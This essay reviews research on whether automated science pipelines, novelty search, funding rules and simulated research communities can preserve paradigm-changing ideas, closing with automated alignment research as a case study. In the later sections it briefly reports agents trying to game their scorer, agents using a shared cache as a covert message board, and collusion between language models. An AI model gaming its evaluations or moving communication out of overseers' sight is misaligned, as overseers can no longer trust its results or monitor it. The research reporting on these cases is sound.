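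Hughes and colleagues use the observer's choice of ℓ to represent what is interesting, and require the observer to fix ℓ without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's output and find anything open-ended. The rule is reasonable, but it makes what counts as learning depend on a standard chosen beforehand. A reader of the *Principia* in 1687 would have learned a great deal if ℓ measured errors in the positions of planets, but almost nothing if it measured errors about the mechanical cause of gravity.

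No artificial system is known to keep producing novelty indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues mention the agent AdA, which trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants and stopped showing much new behavior after about a month. O'Reilly's essay *Open-endedness* argues that evolutionary algorithms, including those designed for variety, also soon exhaust their search space.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

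Formulas for novelty reward trivial differences, so some researchers have replaced them with a language model's judgement. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that AI would need a human sense of what is interesting in order to discover new paradigms as people have. They think language models have absorbed this sense from human writing.

They tested this in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. The agent could practise 15 tasks the researchers considered interesting and 90 they considered boring, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible for it. One version of the agent chose tasks on which its success rate was changing, a measure the researchers call learning progress. The full version also used GPT-3 to classify tasks as interesting or boring, and practised those classified as boring only a thousandth as often as it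 otherwise would have.

| How the agent chose tasks | Learned, of 105 possible tasks | Learned, of 15 interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The agent learned more tasks overall when it mostly ignored the ones the model labeled boring, so the method worked. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and the experiment tested whether the model's judgments would match theirs. The model did nearly as well as an ideal judge on that test. People tend to misjudge a reframing when it is first proposed, and a model that misjudged it in the same way would cut the effort spent on it by a factor of a thousand, a far larger penalty than most of the biases measured in reviewers.

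A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a language model to write new tasks as code. A judge then compares each task with the most similar ones in an archive and decides whether it is interesting. Its developers modelled this comparison on how researchers check the literature before publishing, so, like the AI Scientist's novelty check, it could reject a revival of an old idea.

Language models can also carry out the steps of MAP-Elites. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), one model writes opinion pieces and stories, while another rates their quality and assigns them to cells, for example by whether a story is closer to romance or horror. When the researchers removed the cells and kept only the texts with the highest quality ratings, the method produced good writing across much less of the range. For a story about a spy and a politician, simpler methods tended to have the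 spy stab the politician, while the full method produced one in which the spy "transformed into the monster and killed everyone".

The method's advantage was smaller in human ratings than on the automated measure. Readers' ratings gave the full method 0.772 for combined quality and variety, compared with 0.650 for selection on quality alone, without the cells. But sampling many texts from one fixed prompt, with no search, scored almost as high at 0.767, and readers rated the average text from that prompt slightly higher than the average text from the full method.

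### Variety in the service of a fixed score

Several systems for writing programs keep a varied set of programs because variety helps them reach higher scores. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models rewrite programs, which an automatic evaluator then scores. Its database borrows from MAP-Elites, so a program doesn't have to be the best overall to serve as a starting point. AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers made it start from the original program every time, which shows that building on earlier results helps but not whether keeping varied ones does. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) also rejects proposed programs that are too similar to those it already has, which saves evaluations.

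The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) gives better evidence for keeping weaker versions. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions that still work. It chooses which version to build on partly by score and partly by how few descendants each has. Its success rate on a set of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%. The best version's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents. When its developers removed the archive and built only on the latest version, the agent improved much less.

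In all three systems, the final judgment comes from a fixed evaluator. Their archives could help an idea that scores poorly at first but later wins on the accepted test, as neural networks did on ImageNet, by preserving it until it improves. They do not help an idea that implies the test measures the wrong thing. The archive might keep such an idea for a while, but its descendants could earn a higher score only by doing better on that same test.

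Novelty search has no final score to improve, so in principle it could reach a paradigm-breaking idea. POET and the version of OMNI that invents its own tasks only partly avoid this kind of scoring, because they generate new problems but still score how well an agent solves each one. All of these methods need a criterion for what counts as new or worthwhile, and so far that has come from their developers or from a model of human taste.

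### Features that existing concepts supply

In the poetry experiment in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, GPT-4 had to match each poem to the closest form on a fixed list: haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick or hymn. If a poet had just invented free verse, the system would have filed the poem under one of these forms, perhaps hymn, and kept it only if it scored higher than the best poem already there. Similarly, in a scientific archive sorted by discipline and method, a reframing would have to compete with the best conventional work in whichever cell looked closest.

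The same researchers found that a feature can also distort what the search produces. When they sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories neglected how the two characters interacted. Their method also seems to have overfit to its automated judge, because human and automated ratings agreed less among texts with nearly perfect automated scores. A research pipeline that filled its cells with ideas written to look different would have little real variety.

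An archive can contain a reframing without anyone recognising it. If 10,000 cells hold one idea each and a laboratory can test only 50, someone has to choose which ones, and a biased scorer could reject the reframing at that stage. One answer is to involve a person earlier. Woolley and Stanley combined novelty search with a human user who watched the behaviours on a screen and selected interesting ones during the search. A person can notice promise that no formula covers, but the evidence from grant reviewing suggests that people also miss it.

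Testing everything would avoid the choice, but this is practical only where tests are quick and inexpensive. Novelty search had to test about 35,000 robots on average to solve the hard maze. The AI Scientist limits each attempt at an experiment to one hour, and at an hour each, 35,000 tests would take one machine four years. If each test were a full research project with the $3,000 budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, they would cost about $105 million in total.

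### Stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley, who defend these methods, concede that nobody can tell in advance which early steps, or "stepping stones", will lead to something valuable. They argue that this is a reason to keep anything truly different, since an objective often fails to reward the right steps. On this view, an archive in 1500 wouldn't have needed a cell for Sun-centred astronomy, as long as it preserved the odd ideas from which someone could later build it.

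The maze results partly support this reply. A very coarse grid usually worked, and even a search using a badly chosen feature, distance from the goal, solved the hard maze in 11 runs, compared with 3 for selection for closeness to the goal. But the coarse grid was still based on the right feature, and the badly chosen feature failed in most runs because it grouped useful steps with dead ends. The reply therefore depends on how often the features people choose happen to separate the ideas that lead to a reframing from stronger conventional rivals, which nobody has measured in science.

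A pipeline could improve its chances of keeping a reframing by maintaining several archives, each sorting ideas by different features. If each archive had a 10% chance of separating the reframing from its rivals, and these chances were independent, the probability that at least one of 20 archives would keep it would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The pipeline would have to store and develop roughly 20 times as many ideas.

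The search could also find its own features. Antoine Cully's AURORA (2019) trains a neural network to compress records of what robots do into a few numbers, uses those numbers as the features, and retrains the network as the search continues. The developer doesn't have to name the features. But compression tends to preserve the ways existing solutions differ most. If one model in 10,000 puts the Sun at the centre, the central body varies only about 1/2,500 as much as a feature that splits the models evenly, so a compressor is unlikely to represent it.

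*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests asking a language model for features that a person would typically care about in a given field. This might turn up ideas beyond the field's current concepts if the model has also learned from older texts. For example, a model in Copernicus's time trained on ancient as well as current texts could have proposed which body is at the centre as a feature, because Aristarchus had already put the Sun there. The method would be weakest for a reframing with no such precedent.

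A 2020 successor to POET has a more promising approach for research, because nobody has to name the new concept. It describes each obstacle course by how the existing walkers rank on it, so two courses count as different if the walkers rank differently on them. A pipeline could describe proposals by how a varied group of reviewers ranks them. Newton's theory would have had a different profile from Descartes's, because readers who cared most about prediction would have ranked it first and those who cared most about mechanism would have ranked it last. The archive could have kept both theories without anyone deciding which group was right. But this works only if the reviewers disagree, and models from different companies tend to give similar ratings.

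## Changing who selects: simulated research communities and funding experiments

An archive protects weak-looking ideas inside a single search. Institutions can also protect them through how they allocate money, computing time and credit. Human science has many funders, journals and laboratories, so an idea that one of them rejects may survive at another. A rejected idea gets no second chance in a pipeline with one scorer unless its designers build one in.

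### Why a community should split its effort

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), asked whether scientists who each follow the evidence could still form a badly run community. He imagined that the evidence favoured phlogiston over Lavoisier's chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon one day in 1787, when an experiment reversed the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch from phlogiston to Lavoisier's chemistry at noon. It would be better to have some chemists working on each theory, whichever one they believe.

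Kitcher's more realistic case is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory anyway, and geologists eventually accepted that continents move.

In his model, a method's chance of success rises as people join it and then levels off. Suppose 100 agents can work on a problem using method A or method B. If n agents use A and m use B, A's chance of success is 0.8(1 − e^(−n/20)) and B's is 0.3(1 − e^(−m/10)).

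| Agents on A | Agents on B | A works | B works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last column assumes the two methods succeed or fail independently, whereas Kitcher assumed, to simplify the algebra, that they could not both succeed. Taking 30 agents off A lowers its chance of success by only about two percentage points, because A already had nearly all the agents it could use.

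If each agent's score is the chance that its own method works, an agent on A scores 0.79 and the first agent to try B would score 0.03, so no agent switches. Yet that first agent would add about twenty times as much to the community's chance of success by working on B as by working on A. A pipeline that gives computing time to the ideas with the highest expected scores misallocates it in the same way.

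One remedy is to reward agents for what they add to the joint result. Kitcher's remedy is a prize for a successful method, which everyone who used that method has an equal chance of winning. This makes a crowded method unattractive. In this example, selfish agents would settle at 74 on A and 26 on B, very close to the best split. Kitcher concluded that a desire for fame can sometimes serve a community better than a pure concern for the truth.

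These remedies behave differently if the scorer is biased, which matters more for reframings. Suppose the agents believe that B's ceiling is 0.03 when it is really 0.3. Under the shared prize, no agent then chooses B, because even the first one there would expect less than from a hundredth share of A's prize. Rewarding agents for what they add still puts about six of them on B, and the true chance of success is 0.82. So the right rule for dividing effort can preserve a split despite a large error in the scores.

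Some ideas also need several people working on them before they produce results. In Kitcher's second version of the model, returns start slowly and speed up once a method has a critical mass. If methods A and B each need 20 agents to reach their full chances of success, 80% and 30%, a lone agent moving to B has a 0.2% chance of the prize, compared with 0.8% if it stays on A. If five move together, each has a 0.9% chance. Kitcher suggested that laboratory heads who can take their whole group with them might therefore make a community more flexible. This is a reason for a pipeline to fund a reframing as a group of related projects, because a single trial may be too small to help it.

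### Simulated scientists

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who, unlike Kitcher's, have to find out how promising each method is. Each square on a 101-by-101 grid represents one way of studying a topic, and its height represents the significance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. "Controls" climb without looking at anyone else's work, "followers" prefer squares that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid those squares.

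In simulations, 400 mavericks explored 90% of the significant squares within 200 rounds, while 400 followers explored only 17% in 1,000. Adding ten mavericks to the followers raised the figure to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks had prompted the followers to explore.

Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found a "greater than or equal to" sign in the code where the rule required "greater than". On flat ground, a lone follower would step to a new square, see its own trail behind it, and go back and forth between the two squares for the rest of the simulation. The controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground.

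With the errors fixed, 100 controls, which ignore everyone else, explored 67% of the significant squares in 200 rounds, compared with 37% for mavericks and 23% for followers. A new type, which steered by its neighbours' movements, explored more than 80%, partly because it kept moving after reaching a peak. Mavericks no longer stimulated followers, and all the extra progress in mixed groups came from the mavericks themselves. Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, where the value of one belief depends on many others. They found that copying other agents' successes made hardly any difference when neighbouring positions had unrelated values, and they doubt that anyone can know which kind of landscape a real science has.

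Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, defends mixed communities with a different model. Her "extractors" do new work close to someone else's best discovery, and her "explorers" move as far as they can from what others have done. When agents could see and move only one square, all-explorer groups did best for most of the run. With a range of three or more squares, mixed groups beat both all-explorer and all-extractor groups, because extractors could then find and follow the successful explorers.

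Thoma also reports that when agents had a range of ten squares, extractors found more than four times as much significance per agent as explorers did, although the group needed both. A pipeline that copied its most productive agents, or trained on their output, would therefore gradually lose its explorers. When agents could move anywhere on the grid, progress slowed again because extractors neglected the lower hill once somebody had found the higher one. AI agents that can search a whole literature in minutes are probably closer to this last case than human specialists are.

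None of these landscapes contains a reframing. Weisberg and Muldoon assume that scientists agree about what is significant, and say that all their agents are doing normal science. A Kuhnian revolution would change the heights of the squares, and some agents would keep climbing the old hills. The models support dividing effort between approaches, but we can't use them to determine how many agents should work to a different standard.

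### Talking less and copying success

Communication can also end a good line of research early. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%, and a laboratory drops the new method if it fails in at least six of its first ten trials. The laboratory will drop the better method by chance about 17% of the time. If every other laboratory acts on the first one's results, the whole community will lose the method just as often. If three laboratories run their own trials without seeing one another's results, all three will drop it less than 0.5% of the time.

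In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) used a formal model of this problem and found that a community can keep its diversity either by limiting information or by having members with extreme beliefs. When a community did both, diversity lasted indefinitely, so the agents never settled on an answer. Other modellers dispute how widely the benefit of limiting information applies, and in some of their models more communication helps.

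Isolating research groups from one another protects an idea from bad luck but not from a bias the groups share. The three laboratories' trials fail independently, but if all three use the same language model to decide whether the method is worth trying, they will tend to reject it together. To avoid this, separate groups of agents would need different scorers as well as separate results.

Institutions also choose who does the selecting. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled this in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In their simulation, laboratories that publish more have more successors, who inherit their methods. Careless methods produce more papers, so they spread without anyone intending to cheat, and false findings increase. Replication slows this process but doesn't stop it. Suppose careless laboratories publish twice as much as careful ones, and each new generation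 copies methods in proportion to output. If 10% of laboratories start out careless, 78% will be careless after five generations. A pipeline that copies its highest-scoring agents runs the same process much faster, and an unusual idea that needs slow, careful tests would do badly in it.

### Funding rules tried on people

The best field evidence on patient funding comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tolerated early failure, rewarded long-term success and let its investigators change direction. National Institutes of Health grants had shorter review cycles, predefined goals and little tolerance for failure. Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on the other grants,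 and their research moved into newer topics. They also had more flops, as expected if they were taking more risks.

The institute chooses its investigators, so some of the difference may come from its skill at picking people who were about to do well. The study also measures impact by citations. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that judging ideas before they have results disadvantages novel work, since patient funders delay that judgement.

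Long-term funding alone would not be enough for current agents. The ones that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped their most ambitious aims early and left more than half of their budgets unspent. To get the benefits of long-term funding, a pipeline would have to stop its agents from quitting early and its scorer from cutting them off.

If scoring is delayed until every idea has had four rounds of development, the same amount of computing covers a quarter as many ideas. The delay makes sense for ideas that start badly and improve, but it wastes resources on those that never improve.

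Another approach leaves part of the decision to chance. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall argued in 2016 for a "modified lottery", in which reviewers remove weak proposals and a random draw picks among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used such a draw for grants aimed at transformative research.

How much a lottery helps depends on which ideas are entered. In the earlier equal-spread example, reframings score one standard deviation below conventional ideas on average. The table compares selection rules for a batch of 10,000 ideas, 100 of them reframings, when there is room for 500 projects.

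| Rule | Reframings funded, on average |
|---|---|
| Top 500 by score | 0.4 |
| Top 400, then 100 drawn from the next 600 | 0.4 |
| Top 400, then 100 drawn from all the rest | 1.3 |
| 500 drawn from the top half | 1.6 |
| 500 drawn from everything | 5 |

A random draw among ideas near the funding line is the easiest kind to defend, but here it barely changes the number of reframings funded, because few score that close to the line. Reserving a fifth of the places for a draw among all the rejected ideas triples that number. Nearly all of the 100 projects chosen this way would be ordinary ideas that scored poorly, often for good reason, so this makes sense only where projects are inexpensive.

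Because the draw is random, the reserved places also show what the scorer has been rejecting, which a pipeline can't learn if it funds only the highest-scoring ideas. If none of 100 randomly drawn rejects turns out well, probably fewer than about 3% of all the rejected ideas would have. If ten turn out well, the scorer is flawed, and its developers can learn from those ten examples.

Some funders instead let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest. Denmark's Villum Foundation, for example, has given reviewers a "golden ticket" to rescue a proposal the others would reject. This favors ideas that reviewers disagree about. In the earlier example where reviewers disagree about reframings, averaging five reviews let just under 2% of reframings through. If one score above the cutoff were enough, about a third would get through, while the share of conventional ideas would stay at 5% because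 reviewers agree about those.

That is a very large gain, but it depends on reviewers disagreeing. If five copies of a model give a reframing the same low score, none of them will use its golden ticket on it. Nonsense can also divide reviewers, which is why golden tickets are usually scarce. Lotteries and golden tickets have so far yielded little evidence about reframings, because nobody knows what the unfunded proposals would have produced.

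### Institutions for AI agents

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, the closest thing so far to a funding system for AI agents. The deployment has about ten thousand agents. A few hundred are principal investigators, which keep their own records and direct the others in groups of about a hundred. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget. Each investigator in the invited laboratories decides whether to propose a project or write an argument against doing the work. Three judges score every proposal, one for its method, one for its value and one for whether it is worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals get computing time.

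The design assigns investigators the roles of maverick, follower and skeptic, and lets them see one another's results only at periodic conferences, so that different approaches have time to develop. It relies more on rules than on instructions, and some evidence supports this choice. Asaria and colleagues cite a simulated market in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between language models from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a prompt telling them not to collude did not reliably reduce it. Prompts asking for novelty have also been disappointing, which is a reason to doubt the maverick role if it consists mainly of telling an agent to be a maverick.

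The separate judge for boldness is a sensible idea, but its effect is unknown. It scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other two judges. If that gap were the same for every proposal, it would not affect the ranking. The ranking does depend on how the scores are combined. If the panel averages them, a proposal that gains 20 points for boldness but loses 15 each for method and value still falls behind. Funding some proposals on the boldness score alone would protect bold ones better.

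Research City's main result so far concerns training a language model by enlarging a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computation, but other laboratories in the city tested the underlying claim and did not all agree, and the papers have had no outside review. This is normal science in pursuit of a goal the mayor set. But early papers show a small dispute about standards, over whether the computation used to train the small model should count. In one paper, the same kind of result led to opposite conclusions depending on whether that computation was counted. A different laboratory then won funding to repeat the work with it included. So these agents can question how their field measures results, at least on matters of accounting.

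Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with a central planner or an unorganised swarm given the same computing budget. They cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents with investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on an equal budget. They have proposed, but not yet run, a lottery for proposals near the funding line, and on the figures above it would do little for reframings. They note that their system could test delayed scoring by comparing long projects with short ones, but they report no such comparison. Their design does not reserve computing time for the lowest-scoring ideas or keep ideas because scorers disagree about them.

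Groups of agents may be hard to keep apart. In one Research City project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computing system, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations used a shared software cache as a message board. An experiment on isolated groups would have to separate their machines as well as their instructions.

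Djajadikerta proposes running such experiments deliberately. Researchers could run many populations of agents that are identical except for, say, team size or how steep their hierarchy is, whereas nobody can create two human laboratories that differ in only one respect. He points to Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the early Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge as small groups with enough protection to pursue work that looked unproductive. He reports no experiment, however. Those three places are also famous because they succeeded, so we can't infer from them how many protected groups achieved nothing.

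The difficulty is choosing what to measure. If an automated reviewer grades each population's papers, the experiment will favour whichever institution produces papers that score highly with that reviewer, and a biased reviewer would hide the effect the researchers were looking for. Experimenters could avoid this by using agents whose models were trained only on data from before a certain date, then counting how many groups kept working on an idea that later succeeded. They should also count the groups that kept working on ideas that later failed, since an institution that never drops an idea would do well on the first count.

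## Automated alignment research as a test case

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. It is a useful test of the Kuhnian worry because developers are already automating it, even though many researchers in the field think it has no settled paradigm. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that people in the field disagree about which existing work is good. Some think nearly all the work that matters is conceptual, such as clarifying what an agent is, while others think conceptual work is almost irrelevant.

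Developers have started with problems whose results can be scored numerically. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a study in which nine Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. This problem is a proxy for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

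Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored the agents on the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and s is its accuracy when it has only the weak model's help. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's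 judgements.

### Ten failures and a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already described a similar agent, which they scored on how often the trained model still failed.

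For each failure, five agents shared a survey of the literature and a leaderboard for up to 48 hours. An agent would write a short paper describing a training method and, if a monitor approved the code, use it to train a small model for about half an hour. An evaluator then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks:

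closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark stays at or below its baseline. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following, but this check could only catch large drops. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, though never enough to be disqualified.

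For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The geometric mean also put people with only one attempt at a disadvantage, because a proposal that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and left a third unchanged would have scored zero, and its author couldn't have revised it. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal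 both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

The checks on whether the methods generalise are good. For each of the ten failures, the team kept one benchmark secret from the agents, and the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on it every time. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to correct all ten failures at once. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model.

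The results depended heavily on using several benchmarks. When agents working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) were scored on only one benchmark, their winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Higher scores also stopped helping after a point. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so it remains unclear whether the benefit levels off. Some agents in both this study and the weak-to-strong study also tried to game the scorer.

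### What a new definition would have scored

In this study, deception means stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure. Suppose an agent objected that deceiving people means giving them false beliefs, and trained a model to stop using carefully chosen true statements to mislead them. If the model still told as many lies, it would close none of the gap on any benchmark and score zero. An agent that argued for the new definition without training a model would have nothing to submit.

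A new definition could still have scored well if acting on it also happened to reduce lying. But it would have had to help on every benchmark, because with a geometric mean, a single Kuhn loss makes the whole score zero.

The other tests wouldn't have helped it, because the team chose each secret benchmark to test the same mechanism as the public ones and gave Petri's auditor instructions that named that mechanism. The human researchers faced the same restriction, since every submission had to pass a check that it addressed the correct failure. We therefore can't learn from the study whether people are better than agents at questioning a definition.

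Chen and colleagues also tried requiring novelty in extra runs on sycophancy and power seeking, where an agent could train a model only if an automated judge rated its method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Automated judges rated the winning methods more novel than the human proposals. When tested with Petri, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, while the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely better than no training. The judge rated only how the training worked, so a new idea about what to train for would not have raised the score.

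Definitions of alignment failures change, and the study's sycophancy benchmarks include an example. A 2023 benchmark tests, among other things, whether a model flatters users when it gives feedback on their work. ELEPHANT, from 2025, extends sycophancy to social situations, such as telling users they behaved well in a personal dispute when most people think they didn't. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to plain supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the best methods closed about 40% of the gap on the feedback test but less than 2% on ELEPHANT. With any training method allowed, the figures were 68% and 33%.

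So a model can improve a lot by the older definition and hardly at all by the newer one, even when agents are trying to improve both. The agents could make progress on social sycophancy once people had turned it into a benchmark. The reframing was small, but people had done it before the agents started.

### Whether alignment needs ideas that agents would miss

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the weak-to-strong study, has argued since 2022 for first building an AI system just good enough to help align more capable ones. Wen and colleagues make the related argument that agents can take over well-specified problems, which frees people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would then help people train agents on problems whose answers nobody can grade. On this view, the bottleneck moves from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

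They also question whether agents need research taste, since enough variety might substitute for it. But agents produce little variety unless somebody imposes it. In the weak-to-strong study, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches. Giving each agent a different, loosely described direction kept their approaches different and produced a higher final score. In the later study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy were versions of one approach. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents working on jailbreaks five different human ideas to start from. At first the methods were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over nearly four of eight possible families, but by the second half of the run that number had fallen to little more than one.

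In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth compares people who delegate alignment research to AI to a client who hires an expert in a subject the client doesn't understand. The client may be unable to explain what is needed, or to tell a real solution from one that only looks right. Hiring a better expert doesn't remove this problem, because the bottleneck is the client's ignorance. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* reports that Wentworth later argued that the most likely route to disaster is "slop", meaning plausible work that doesn't solve the problem, rather than AI systems that scheme against people. It finds this view plausible.

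One objection is that an AI system that produces slop about safety should also produce slop about how to make AI more capable, and so never become dangerous. I don't think this works, because capabilities research can be scored with reliable metrics much more often. Agents can use those metrics to discard bad ideas about capabilities, while equally bad ideas about safety survive.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that alignment includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and which people systematically misjudge. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could then make errors that neither they nor people notice, and a developer could release a dangerous system believing it to be safe.

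Carlsmith makes the dispute more tractable by sorting research according to how people can judge it. They can judge some work by checking whether a number went up, and some by the ordinary standards of science, such as experiments, predictions and mathematics (he calls this "normal science", in a looser sense than Kuhn's). The rest is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, and he thinks their record of doing so is much weaker.

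Physicists could test relativity by experiment and mathematics, so it isn't conceptual research in this sense. A reframing can therefore change a field's deepest concepts and still be testable. If the new ideas alignment needs are like relativity, agents could help test them, although the ideas might earn no credit on a fixed benchmark. Wentworth's worry is most serious for ideas that can't be tested until it is too late, such as a plan for controlling an AI system far more capable than people.

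Carlsmith expects that safely building such a system will require some untestable conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can get as far as an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers without major advances of that kind. Automated experiments could also improve methods for judging arguments. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reach those results.

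The two Anthropic studies are good evidence about work scored by a number, and Wentworth could accept all their results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions about AI did much worse, which supports his side somewhat. But those questions could still be studied by experiment, so nobody has yet tested agents on the kind of work the two sides disagree about most.

### Metrics in a field without a paradigm

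Kuhn thought that a field without a paradigm usually has several competing schools, each with its own view of which facts matter. In the early eighteenth century, some researchers studying electricity concentrated on attraction, while others treated electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. The fluid school had trouble explaining some attractions and repulsions. But thinking of electricity as a fluid led people to try to bottle it, which produced the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory, which could explain the jar, gave the field its first paradigm.

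A benchmark of electrical attraction experiments drawn up in 1740 would have given a low rank to the school that treated electricity as a fluid. It would have imposed one school's standards on the others. It couldn't have been biased against breaking with accepted standards, because the field had none. The argument from incommensurability should take the same form for alignment. Scoring agents on how models behave in tests favours the researchers who already think such tests are the right measure, and gives no credit for a better theory of what a goal is.

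Automation could then settle the dispute even if neither side persuades the other. Suppose that benchmarks can score half of a field's output, and that agents multiply this half by ten. Scorable work would then make up 91% of the output, and new researchers and new models would learn from it what good work looks like. One reply is Wen and colleagues' point about freeing people for riskier problems. If everyone who had done the scorable work moved to work that benchmarks can't score, the amount of that work would double, though its share of the total would still fall from half to a sixth.

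So far there is only slight evidence that metrics are entrenching a paradigm in alignment research. Chen and colleagues' agents converged on one training method for each failure. The researchers attribute this to the dominant literature, but the agents sometimes switched when another method scored better. The researchers also describe their benchmarks as proxies and used several for each failure.

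Early agreement on metrics would also have benefits. Kuhn thought a first paradigm let scientists stop arguing about foundations and study a narrower set of problems in detail. The danger is agreeing on a poor measure, such as the single benchmark in the prompt-injection test.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark. They suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into an evaluation, which could keep the metrics from becoming fixed too early. Someone would still have to recognise the behaviour as a failure, and neither study rewarded its agents for doing that.
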